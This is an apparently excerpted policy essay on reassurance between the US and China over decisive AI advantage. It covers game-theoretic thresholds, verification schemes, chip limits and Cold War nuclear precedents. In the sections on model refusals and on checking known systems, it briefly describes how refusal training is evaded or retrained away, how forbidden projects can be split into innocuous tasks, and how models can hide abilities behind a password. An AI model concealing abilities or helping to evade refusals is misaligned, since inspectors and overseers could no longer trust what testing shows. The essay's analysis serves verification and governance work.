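There are good reasons to doubt that AGI would make conquest possible. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons. The attacker could not test such a complicated plan in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, vary its procedures unpredictably and disconnect important systems from networks. But Fearon worries that AGI could help individuals and small groups carry out mass subversion. A state could presumably do the same, and nuclear weapons are a poor defence against subversion.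 China's leaders might reasonably think that q is low for a conquest of China and much higher for an attempt to turn its public against the Party.

Doubt can also be dangerous. Kreps expects the period before AGI to be the most unstable, because governments will misjudge what their rivals can do. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to succeed has a high q. Mueller, another contributor to the same volume, warns that such a fear could lead to preventive action.

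Attempts at reassurance can accidentally raise q, and this can leave B more afraid than before. Patell and Guest warn that new oversight of AI-derived weapons might lead adversaries to think such weapons are close. Suppose a measure lowers p from 0.3 to 0.2 but raises q from 0.4 to 0.7. B's estimate of its chance of being dominated then rises from 12% to 14%.

Public boasting can make a rival think a decisive advantage is both more achievable and more likely to be used. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei's 2024 call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese reader who took this seriously would conclude that a decisive advantage was possible and that at least one American company leader wanted his side to use it.

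### From preventing war to encouraging caution

Patell and Guest's game ends in war or peace, but the same reasoning can apply to a government deciding how carefully to test its own AI. What follows is an inference from their model, not one of their results, and its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose B can respond to its fear by hurrying. Hurrying makes accidents more likely, which adds an expected loss of k. For example, k is 5 if hurrying adds a 5% chance of an accident as bad as domination. Hurrying also gives B a chance, h, of averting a domination that would otherwise happen. For simplicity, assume again that B is certain A will get its advantage.

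If B is careful, its average loss is p × V_B. If it hurries, it loses k from accidents and still faces domination with probability (1 − h) × p. Being careful is at least as good when:

p ≤ k/(h × V_B)

With k = 5, h = 0.5 and V_B = 100, the threshold is 0.1, half the threshold for waiting rather than attacking. B must therefore be considerably more confident in A's promise before it will finish its tests.

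A rival needs more reassurance to be cautious than to stay peaceful, because haste protects it at a smaller loss than an attack would. In this game, an attack always works and lowers the rival's payoff by 20. Haste works half the time and lowers it by 5, which is equivalent to a loss of 10 for full protection. The same result holds whenever the loss from haste divided by its chance of working (k/h) is less than the loss from attacking (c). This is probably the usual case, since a war between great powers would be extremely damaging and a shorter test programme may seem to have almost no downside.

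The table shows B's average losses when it can choose among all three responses.

| Chance of betrayal (p) | Careful | Hurry | Attack | B's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 7.5 | 20 | Careful |
| 0.15 | 15 | 12.5 | 20 | Hurry |
| 0.25 | 25 | 17.5 | 20 | Hurry |
| 0.40 | 40 | 25 | 20 | Attack |

B attacks only if p is above 0.3 when haste is available, but would attack above 0.2 without it, so haste is partly a substitute for war. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that a rival may refrain from attacking if it believes it can still win the race. Peace then depends on the rival continuing to race.

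A diplomatic success could therefore leave AI no safer. If American promises lowered p from 0.4 to 0.15, they would prevent a war, but B would respond by cutting its tests short. People watching only for signs of conflict would not notice this problem.

The result depends on how much B thinks rushing would help. The ministers with the half-finished test programme could deploy eleven weeks sooner by leaving the fault unexplained. If they think this would give them a 50% chance of protecting themselves, they will finish the tests only if they put the chance of betrayal at 10% or lower. If they think it would give them only a 10% chance, they can finish the tests even if they put the chance of betrayal at 50%. A government just behind its rival needs the most reassurance, because it has the best chance of catching up. The race models with capable laggards support this conclusion.

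As in the race models, fear of accidents can have the same effect as reassurance. Doubling k from 5 to 10 raises the threshold for caution from 0.1 to 0.2, just as halving the fear of domination would.

There is also a good argument that k should be high whenever the fear of domination is. Katzke and Futerman observe that an AI system able to defeat a superpower's military would, if it escaped control, threaten the state that built it. They add that the risk of losing control is theoretically highest when capability grows very rapidly, as it must to give a decisive advantage. A government that believes AI can give it or a rival such an advantage should therefore also believe that losing control is a serious danger. Suppose it thinks that haste adds a 30% chance of an accident as bad as domination. Then k is 30, and with h still at 0.5 the government will be careful unless p is above 0.6,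 so it would need less reassurance to be careful than to keep the peace.

Real leaders may not reason this consistently. They can easily believe that a rival's system will work exactly as its makers hope and that their own engineers can handle any faults. In the same volume as Fearon's chapter, Brundage argues that competition is already leading AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. If so, developers sometimes accept accident risks under pressure, though commercial pressure differs from a fear of losing power.

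B also ignores some of the harm its haste could cause, because an accident in one country may damage others. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds shared dangers such as misuse and AI systems that pursue the wrong aims to a series of race games, and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation. Since A could suffer from B's accidents, it has a reason to keep reassuring B even after the threat of war has passed.

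### What the assumptions leave out

In Patell and Guest's game, an attack always stops A from gaining its advantage. In reality, B might destroy some data centres and miss others. If an attack works only half the time, B will wait as long as p is no higher than 0.4, which is twice the earlier threshold. This widens the gap between the threshold for preventing war and the threshold for encouraging caution, which stays at 0.1.

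The game also treats large penalties as harmless to a restrained A, but they would not be if someone could trigger them by mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a restrained A incurs the penalty after a false alarm. A penalty of 60 then means an average loss of 6, which A will accept to avoid losing 20 in an attack. A penalty of 300 would mean an average loss of 30, which A would refuse. The power-shift problem requires very large penalties, so errors in detecting a violation could make even an honest government unwilling to make the necessary promise.

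These thresholds don't predict what a particular government will do. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance decides which disputes end in fighting. Depending on whether its cabinet is cautious or complacent, a government might shorten its tests well below the calculated threshold or keep to its schedule well above it.

The largest simplification is that only A can gain the advantage and only B has to trust. The United States and China are both trying to build more powerful AI, and each is unsure how far the other will get, so each needs both to make a promise and to believe one. Patell and Guest leave mutual restraint to later research. Mutual restraint could be easier to sustain than a one-sided promise, because a state that broke its word would release its rival from a matching promise. But that prospect deters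 a state only while its rival can still do harm, and a decisive advantage would remove that ability.

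## Measures that could reassure a rival about AI

A promise of restraint is most convincing when breaking it would be ruinous or impossible. Most of the measures a government could adopt quickly would make betrayal only somewhat more damaging or awkward for it. Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would remove a state's ability to threaten its rivals' survival. If Beijing were certain that Washington had given such a guarantee, it would not need to worry about who won the next American election. Nobody yet knows how to provide that certainty, and the measures that come closest would require a state to give up some control over its own weapons and computers.

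### Pledges and regular talks

The United States has already pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. A president could declare that these pledges cover AI. Beijing would see only a verbal promise, and breaking it would mainly damage the president's reputation. Patell and Guest cite Takei, who concluded from a survey experiment that the prospect of such damage can make assurances credible, but they doubt that this prospect would restrain a state with a decisive advantage.

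A general pledge is also easy to evade, because an American president could deny that a propaganda campaign violated anyone's sovereignty. It would be harder to deny breaking a specific pledge, such as a promise never to use AI to impersonate Chinese officials or secretly influence the Chinese public. That pledge would address the Communist Party's fear of losing power more directly, but a president might be reluctant to make it, since opponents would accuse him of protecting a dictatorship. Mazarr proposes a different pledge, that the two countries not attack each other's AI projects.

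Regular talks give a rival new evidence as governments and their aims change. They also let American officials find out, before a crisis, whether Beijing believes their assurances. The incident channel the two countries agreed to set up in 2026 might help with this. If a new administration cancelled the talks, Beijing would at least have a warning. But diplomats can give sincere assurances without knowing what their own intelligence agencies are planning.

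### Rules for the American government

A government can also write restraint into its own procedures. Washington could let only a few officials use AI models without the usual limits, monitor that use, and require a public process before anyone changed the limits. Patell and Guest expect these rules to make breaking a promise of restraint slightly harder. Beijing could read the rules but could not inspect the monitoring records, and a later president could repeal the rules.

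The weapons most likely to frighten Beijing would probably fall under special access programmes, the Pentagon's procedures for its most sensitive projects. The defence secretary can waive normal reporting on a programme and share some information with only a handful of people in Congress. Patell and Guest suggest banning these waivers for weapons developed with AI. The ban would make it harder to hide a secret plan from Congress, but officials could evade it by disputing which weapons it covers, especially once AI contributes to most military research.

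Congress could also tighten its control over the use of force. The War Powers Resolution requires a president to end unauthorised hostilities within 60 days, but the Obama administration argued that its 2011 air strikes in Libya did not count as hostilities. A new law could require the president to consult Congress before any first strike. Its wording would determine whether it covered AI-run attacks. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it would not have applied to an AI-run cyberattack that involved no troops and finished in an hour.

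For regime security, the rules on covert action matter more than the rules on war. American law defines covert action as secret activity to "influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad", which would include an attempt to turn the Chinese public against the Party. The president normally must notify the intelligence committees in Congress before an operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances he can tell only eight senior members, or tell the committees afterwards "in a timely fashion", a phrase whose meaning Congress and the White House have disputed. Congress could replace that phrase with a fixed deadline and require the president to inform more committees. That would make a secret campaign riskier for a president, but only if some members of Congress objected to undermining the Party, and many might not.

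New rules on AI weapons may also draw a rival's attention to them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a nation close to an "absolutely potent surprise-attack weapon" might have reason to renounce it, to keep a desperate enemy from striking first. But renouncing the weapon could also confirm that the nation was close to having it, and so make the rival more afraid.

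Patell and Guest think the benefits of such rules probably outweigh this risk, because a new rule is only weak evidence that a decisive weapon is coming. A government could reduce the risk further by writing rules that don't mention AI. A law covering all covert operations, or all secret weapons programmes, would restrain the use of AI without suggesting that a breakthrough was near.

### What AI models refuse to do

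Developers write documents, called model specifications or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave. They then train the models to follow these documents, for example by having people rate the models' answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents. If the training worked perfectly, American models would refuse to help threaten another country's survival, even if the president asked.

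Training a model to refuse certain tasks does not work perfectly, and users often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent. A government would have even easier options. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. Officials could also divide a forbidden project into harmless-looking research tasks, or use the model to build a successor without the rule.

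Closing that last gap would require a model to refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same rule. Patell and Guest consider this extremely difficult. They also consider it dangerous, because developers need to be able to change a model's goals when they discover a fault. A measure meant to reassure Beijing could therefore make American AI harder to correct.

It is also unclear how far respect for sovereignty would protect the Party's hold on power. A rule against only invasion and the destruction of a state would not address the Party's fear of subversion. But under a ban on all interference in China's politics, an American model might refuse to help a Chinese dissident write an essay. The best version would probably apply only to covert operations by governments, but a model often has too little information to determine who is using it or why.

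### Who can promise for the companies

Companies, not the US government, write these documents and build the models. An American promise about model behaviour would therefore need the companies' cooperation or a law requiring it. The promise would also have to cover every leading developer, because if four out of five trained their models to refuse, an aggressive government could buy from the fifth.

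A promise from the companies alone would not be enough either. The Pentagon has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Patell and Guest expect that the government might become more closely involved with such companies. A developer's management could sincerely promise restraint and later lose control of how the armed forces used its model. Beijing may also see little difference between the companies and the armed forces, given how Chinese military researchers interpreted AlphaGo.

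The government could write the same limits into its contracts and into law, and accept responsibility for reporting any company that broke them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that a host government should usually discover a violation on its territory before foreign inspectors do. Its rival could blame the company if the government reported the violation promptly, but would have grounds to suspect the government of involvement if it stayed silent.

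### Sharing safety methods and benefits

A state can reassure its rival by giving it something useful, much as nuclear powers have sometimes shared devices that prevent unauthorised launches. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks, if the sender could tolerate the risk of misuse. The recipient can test whether a safety method works, but it cannot easily tell whether the sender has kept a better one for itself. The sender also loses little by breaking the agreement, since it can just stop sharing.

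Some safety methods would encourage caution more than others. In the earlier calculation, haste gave a frightened government a 50% chance of escaping domination, so it was careful only if it put the chance of betrayal at 10% or lower. If a shared method halves the danger of deploying an untested system, hurrying becomes less risky and the threshold falls to 5%. If the method instead speeds up testing, so that skipping the tests saves less time and gives only a 25% chance of escape, the threshold rises to 20%. The first method still makes each hurried deployment safer, but a government that wants its rival to finish testing would do better to share the faster tests.

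Sharing the benefits of AI would affect the rival's motives more directly. In the earlier example, Beijing valued an American success at 40 and its own at 100, which gave it an enmity of 0.6. If a share of the medicines and economic growth raised the value of an American success to 60, enmity would fall to 0.4. Sharing could also help with regime security, because the Party relies on rising living standards for support.

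A rival that was offered a share of AI's benefits would have to trust that they would continue. An American company could offer Chinese users its best model over the internet and cut them off the next day, so accepting the offer could create another chokepoint. If the company handed over the model's weights, it could not take them back, but it would also be giving away a military asset. Barnett and Scher still list mechanisms for sharing benefits as a research question.

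Baker and colleagues point out that a developer could promise access to its best model and secretly keep a stronger one. To rule that out, a rival would have to find out what the developer's known systems can do and whether it has any others.

### Checking known systems

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a government that wants to check a rival's promise needs to know where the rival's AI chips are, how the rival uses them and what the resulting models can do. MIRI is an American research institute that favours an international halt to frontier AI.

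With known systems, inspectors have to establish that the developer has described them truthfully and that they have the promised properties. Suppose American developers declare a model that refuses to help with attacks on China's government. Chinese inspectors want to test it, but the developers will not let them copy it, and the inspectors will not reveal their questions in case the developers train the model to pass. Harack and colleagues describe a way round this:

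1. Equipment in the American data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that matches only the exact model and data in use and does not reveal them.
2. The developers send the model in encrypted form to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there check that the model matches the commitment and run the secret Chinese tests on it.
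4. Only the results leave the building.

Some of the necessary technology exists. Recent AI chips offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets.

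A test cannot prove that a model will always refuse. Developers can train a model to hide an ability until someone enters a password, and a government that wanted to keep the ability would have a motive to order this. Inspectors could look for signs of such training in the data and code, and rerun random parts of the training to check that the developers had described the process truthfully. Even then, their findings would apply only to the version they had tested.

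### Showing that no secret systems exist

It is much harder for a state to prove that it has no secret AI project than to prove that a project exists. It could run a secret project in a data centre that inspectors know about, or build a data centre that they do not know about.

At known sites, inspectors can add up the computing work that the operator has declared and compare it with what the chips did. If a site has 100,000 chips and the inspectors' estimate could be wrong by 5%, the operator could hide the work of 5,000 chips. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as the use of thousands of chips for several months, so inspectors could miss a project of that size.

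Inspectors could look for hidden sites by tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. That would be difficult for chips already in use. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data centre chips in 2023 alone. If inspectors lost track of 1% of them, nearly 40,000 would be missing. Satellites can help find data centres, but a state could put one underground or underwater, or spread the work over many small sites.

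Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover both known and secret systems.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data each chip used | Hackers may defeat them, and a rival may distrust the chips' maker |
| Taps on data cables | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | The most complete versions need redesigned hardware |
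| Power meters and other sensors | More computing than the operator declared | Small projects fall within the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and faked records | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent stories | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and plans | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest point in verification. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching it at a known site but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, it will build a hidden one, so the real chance of catching it is about 30%. This is why Baker and colleagues want several layers to cover each kind of evasion.

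Checks that rely on people, such as whistleblowing and staff interviews, would be the quickest to set up. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, so a large secret project would need many people to keep quiet. Fewer people may be needed as AI takes over more of the research. Whistleblowing would also protect the United States less than China, because the Chinese Communist Party has more power to silence people. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, but Beijing would have to allow them.

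The technical layers need more work. Harack and colleagues estimate that separate monitoring devices might take only several months of focused effort to design, build and deploy, while new features inside chips would take years. They conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could do so after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons. These are expert judgments about equipment that nobody has used against a determined state. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommended having experts try to defeat a proposed system. Such exercises would give better evidence.

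The remaining gaps matter more for regime security than for a rule on training large models. An AI campaign to persuade hundreds of millions of people would probably need a lot of computing power, which inspectors might notice, but using AI to read the messages of a few hundred officials and blackmail some of them might need very little. Baker and colleagues designed most of their methods for large projects and accept that small-scale use of a frontier model could still be dangerous.

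Inspections can frighten the regime being inspected. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn about the security forces that kept him in power, and that foreign governments would use the information to attack his regime. Chinese leaders could have the same worry about inspectors near their security ministries' computers. Automated tests that release only a pass or a fail would help, as would keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites.

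### Limits built into chips

Engineers could build restrictions into AI hardware instead of monitoring how a rival uses its chips. One proposal would place AI chips in tamper-proof cases that check each job against agreed rules. Another would make chips slow down unless they regularly receive a digital licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limits on the speed at which chips can exchange data, which would make it harder to combine thousands of them to train a large model.

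Beijing could inspect the design and a sample of the chips. To escape the limits, Washington would have to break the protection or replace the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Breaking the protection might be far cheaper. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the more ambitious designs might need several more years of development.

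These limits would control the size of a project better than its purpose. They could keep a chip out of a very large training run, but they could not easily distinguish vaccine research from weapons research, or an advertisement from propaganda. They would therefore protect the Party from subversion only if they kept American AI from becoming powerful.

Someone must also control the licences. If China could withhold them, it could shut down American data centres, which no president would accept. Baker and colleagues suggest letting a state issue its own licences while its rival monitors them. China would then know about a violation but could not stop it.

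### A worked example: chips held abroad

Patell and Guest propose that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country. American researchers would use them over the internet, and the host country would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Unlike a cash deposit, which has to be returned eventually, the chips can stay abroad indefinitely because their owner can still use them. A patient aggressor could wait to get a cash deposit back and then attack.

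Suppose the United States has 10 million advanced chips and keeps 1 million of them in a neutral country, where Chinese officials can visit and count them. At $30,000 each, those 1 million chips are worth $30 billion. If Washington broke its promise, it would lose a tenth of its computing power, a serious loss today.

The loss may be trivial by the time the promise matters. Suppose AI helps American companies design better chips and build factories much faster, until the computing power at home equals that of 99 million of the original chips. The million chips abroad would then provide 1% of the total. The $30 billion would also be a smaller share of a much larger economy, so a government about to dominate its rivals would hardly notice losing the chips or the money.

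The United States could solve this part of the problem by keeping a fixed share of its computing power abroad, so that the amount at risk grew with its strength. The share would have to be large. If an aggressive US government would give up 40% of its computing power to dominate China, at least 40% would have to be held abroad to deter it.

It might also get the chips back. Let d be the share held abroad, s the chance that American forces recover the chips before the host can destroy them, and v the share that the government would sacrifice for domination. The deposit deters it only if:

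d × (1 − s) ≥ v

With v at 40% and s at 50%, the United States would have to keep 80% of its computing power abroad. If the chance of recovery rose above 60%, even keeping all of it abroad would not be enough. The calculation also treats the loss as permanent, although a dominant state with automated factories might replace the chips within months.

The best argument for the scheme is that the chips may be a means of attack as well as a deposit. If an operation against China depended on them, the host could stop it partway by cutting the power. The United States would have to secure the chips while attacking its rival, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. But cutting the power would not stop weapons that the AI had already designed.

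Choosing a host is difficult. A close American ally might not dare to seize the chips, while a country friendly to China might seize them on a pretext. Any host with physical access could also try to steal the models running on the chips, and a successful theft would weaken the American lead. The host would also need to know when to act. It would notice a missile attack but might never learn of a secret campaign to divide the Chinese leadership, so the deposit would do little to protect the Party from subversion unless someone could prove what had happened.

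Patell and Guest suggest that the United States might deposit something that powerful AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Fear of losing them seems unlikely to restrain a government willing to destroy a rival state.

### Weapons that can only defend

In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler described "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. Such a weapon might fire only after its sensors detected an attack. States already put electronic locks on nuclear weapons to stop individual officers from using them without authorisation, but an active shield would have to restrain the whole government.

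A rival would need to know that the limits were real, that nobody could remove them and that the state had few weapons without them. It would also have to trust the sensors that unlock the weapons when they detect an attack. The owner would have a motive to fake an attack to unlock its weapons, and an enemy would have a motive to hide a real one to keep them locked. A simpler limit based on location would be harder to fool. For example, a missile that disabled itself on entering Chinese airspace would only have to work out where it was.

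A missile shield can be threatening even if it never fires first. If it stopped every Chinese missile, the United States could attack with other weapons without fearing retaliation. Keeping weapons outside China's borders would also not reassure leaders who expect the danger to come through the internet.

### Automatic penalties

Punishment might be automated when a state can't be trusted to punish itself and its rivals are too weak to punish it. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that would cut power to important American military data centres if it detected an American first strike. They observe that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to China, may already have given Beijing a crude, manual version of this switch by breaking into American infrastructure.

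The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a partial precedent. If a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so nobody had to agree on a new punishment. But that arrangement relied on stronger states to punish a weaker one. The proposed switch would have to work against the strongest state in the world while that state controlled the building where the switch was kept.

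An enemy could also try to trigger the switch with faked evidence of a strike, then attack while the data centres were down. A delay or a human veto would reduce that danger but would give an aggressive government time to disable the switch. As with chips held abroad, the penalty would apply only to detectable attacks. If a state showed it could bind itself this firmly, its rivals might also start demanding that it commit to much more than leaving them alone.

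### Combining several measures

Patell and Guest hope that several weak measures might be convincing together. Suppose Beijing puts the chance of betrayal at 40%, and each measure has a 30% chance of preventing a betrayal that would otherwise happen. If the measures work independently, three would reduce the chance of betrayal to about 14%, and a fourth would reduce it to just under 10%, roughly the level at which the frightened government in the earlier example would finish its safety tests.

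However, the measures may not be independent. A decisive advantage could make voters' anger, a foreign deposit and a treaty partner's complaints unimportant at once. If the four measures would all succeed or fail together, the chance of betrayal would fall only to 28%, and adding more measures of this kind would not reduce it further. Washington would do better to combine measures that fail for different reasons, such as a strict law on covert action, which depends on Congress, and monitoring of data centres, which could warn Beijing in time to respond.

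## What Cold War and later cases show

No government has tried most of these measures on AI, so the nearest evidence comes from nuclear and biological weapons. It bears on whether fear of a rival leads a government to weaken its safeguards and, separately, whether reassurance leads it to restore them. Counting weapons doesn't settle either question, because a state can scrap half its missiles and keep the rest ready to fire within a minute.

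### Minutes to decide

A government with nuclear missiles has to worry that an enemy will destroy them before they can be launched, and that its own officers will launch them by mistake. Waiting for better information makes a mistaken launch less likely but gives the enemy more time to strike. Ministers deciding whether to wait for AI tests to finish face much the same choice.

Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in an interview that from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s he had firmly believed the United States was willing and able to strike first (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*). He was responsible for the systems that controlled the missiles, and because of this fear, he and his colleagues aimed to be able to launch as soon as they detected an attack.

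Soviet satellites could detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders considered an attack confirmed only when radar had tracked the missiles, with about 14 minutes left. One early Soviet missile took 20 minutes to prepare. If crews started when radar confirmed an attack, they would finish about six minutes after the first warheads were due, and by then they would know whether the alarm was false. The missiles of the mid-1970s needed only 60 seconds, and an order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites. Soviet leaders could now launch before an attack landed, so they could also launch in response to a false alarm.

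The United States made a similar choice, and the safety objections there are documented. The National Security Archive (2019) has published documents on how launching after a warning, but before any warhead lands, became part of the American war plan in the late 1970s. William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, argued in 1979 that the warning systems were not good enough to show that American missiles were under attack, and he wanted the option cancelled. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, had called such a launch "inexcusably dangerous" during an intense crisis. On 9 November 1979, the North American air defence command received a false warning of a Soviet attack, but the option stayed in the plan.

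This is good evidence for the first claim, because officials knew about the danger of an accident and accepted it. But besides fearing a surprise attack, American planners also wanted a fast launch so they could destroy Soviet bases and command posts quickly.

Governments that feared a surprise attack also had alternatives to launching on warning. According to a witness, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a general in the early 1960s that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived. Soviet Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin also opposed it. Both countries strengthened their missile silos, which gave some protection against a surprise attack without making an accidental launch more likely.

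### Perimeter

The best-known product of Soviet fear is Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described how it worked, drawing on interviews with its designers and operators:

1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a radio bunker part of the code that unlocks the missiles.
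2. Equipment in the bunker checks for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in contact with the general staff.
3. If it finds both, it sends a launch order to special communications rockets.
4. These rockets fly over the missile fields and transmit the order to fire directly to the missiles, without any action by local crews.

Soviet officers tested the chain in November 1984. According to Blair, only a small team had to be in the bunker, to carry out mechanical procedures. Others remember less automation. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) report in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviet Union had explored an automatic trigger but stopped because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several other officials, including Korobushin, said the trigger was in place but would be switched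 on only in a crisis.

If Korobushin was right, the Soviet Union had removed the most important safeguard, a person who could refuse to fire. Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who wrote about Perimeter, thinks it nonetheless made the world safer. In an interview carried by KPBS (2009), he argued that Soviet leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait to see whether a warning was real, instead of deciding within ten minutes. This is plausible. Perimeter would have made a hasty decision in the Kremlin less likely but an error by sensors or a junior officer in a bunker more likely, and nobody has the data to compare the two risks. The case therefore supports only the claim that fear led the Soviet Union to exchange one kind of accident risk for another, which is weaker than the usual claim.

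The United States had a comparable arrangement that relied on people. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, senior commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

### How frightened was Moscow?

These cases are evidence about fear only if the fear was real. Burr and Savranskaya note that almost all the Soviet officials interviewed thought the United States was preparing for a first strike. But the officials were interviewed after losing the Cold War, and they had an obvious interest in presenting their own side as defensive.

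Historians disagree most about 1983. On 26 September, a Soviet early-warning system showed incoming American missiles. The Conversation recounts that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected an error and did not report the warning to his superiors. Petrov later said that the system was new and that he did not fully trust it. In November, NATO rehearsed a nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83, which many writers believe nearly provoked a Soviet attack.

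Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, disputes this. He finds that the Warsaw Pact watched the exercise calmly and that RYaN, the Soviet intelligence programme for detecting a surprise attack, was nowhere near operational. The National Security Archive (2018) takes the danger more seriously but also finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. Some American officials at the time doubted that the Soviets were really afraid. In early 1984, John McMahon, the acting head of the CIA, wrote that Soviet leaders had previously used international tension to mobilise their population. Reagan asked his ambassador whether the fear was genuine or propaganda, and the National Security Archive concludes that it was both.

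The beliefs of men like Korobushin matter more for safeguards than the events of one week in November. Launch systems take years to build, and Blair dates Perimeter's design to the 1970s, before Reagan took office. The long-standing fear of a first strike is also much better documented than the near-war of 1983.

### Fear of an accident

Fear also led rivals to adopt safeguards. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and the Soviet government broadcast some of its offers over public radio to save time. Both leaders had reason to think they could lose control of events. In June 1963, their governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline, which opened that August.

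Kennedy and Khrushchev still feared each other after the Cuban missile crisis, but they had also learned to fear a war that neither had chosen. The hotline reduced that danger for both by letting them communicate faster. This fits the race models, in which a government becomes more careful when it thinks an accident would be worse. The hotline was also easy to accept because it did not delay any missile launch.

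Locks on nuclear weapons were harder to accept. Kennedy ordered coded locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962, months before the Cuban missile crisis, largely because he worried that allied soldiers or a rogue officer might use them. Some American commanders resisted the locks because a lost or delayed code could prevent a launch. A former missile officer later claimed that the air force, to avoid such delays, had kept the codes on its Minuteman missiles set to all zeros for years, which would have made the locks useless. The air force denied it.

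### Kennedy's speech and the test ban

In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The pledge committed him to little, since he could have resumed testing, but it did expose him to criticism at home. Supporters of Osgood's plan for small, unilateral concessions have treated the speech as a real-world trial of the plan.

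Soviet newspapers printed the full text of President Kennedy's June 1963 speech at American University. Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that it was the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. Less than two months after the speech, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

The treaty changed a safety practice as well as the diplomatic mood, because atmospheric tests had been spreading radioactive fallout around the world. But the speech was only one of several causes. Khrushchev had been shaken by the Cuban missile crisis and was quarrelling with Mao's China, and the governments had been discussing a test ban for years. The three states also gave up little, because they could keep testing weapons underground. Whatever Khrushchev came to believe about Kennedy, the arms race continued,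 and the Soviet Union built hundreds of new long-range missiles during the rest of the decade.

An earlier attempt, the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, had gone worse. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) includes it as a case. Moscow declared in March 1958 that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too, but the moratorium took hold only seven months later, after many hurried tests. It lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing. If governments announced a pause in AI development well in advance, they might cause a similar rush.

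### Sharing locks and laboratory methods

The United States also tried to make its rival's nuclear weapons safer. In December 1962, John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, described the new locks on American weapons in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would install something similar. The disclosure carried little risk, because knowing that a lock exists does not help an enemy open it.

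The Soviet Union did adopt locks. By the time Blair described Perimeter, the general staff held codes that prevented lower-ranking officers from launching missiles without permission. It is much less clear that McNaughton's speech was the reason, because the Communist Party had always worried about its officers' loyalty and would have wanted central control anyway. The same domestic motive may lead Beijing to test its AI systems, and it makes the effect of American openness hard to isolate.

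Contact between scientists is another possible route. In a report for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argues that cooperation between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories helped China become a responsible nuclear state. In the 1990s, the laboratories worked together on guarding and keeping track of nuclear material. That work ended after members of Congress accused China of stealing American weapons secrets. Hecker helped lead this kind of cooperation, so he is not a neutral judge. Chinese scientists may also have wanted better methods whatever they thought of American intentions. If so, technical help can improve safety without first making a rival less afraid.

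### Gorbachev's concessions

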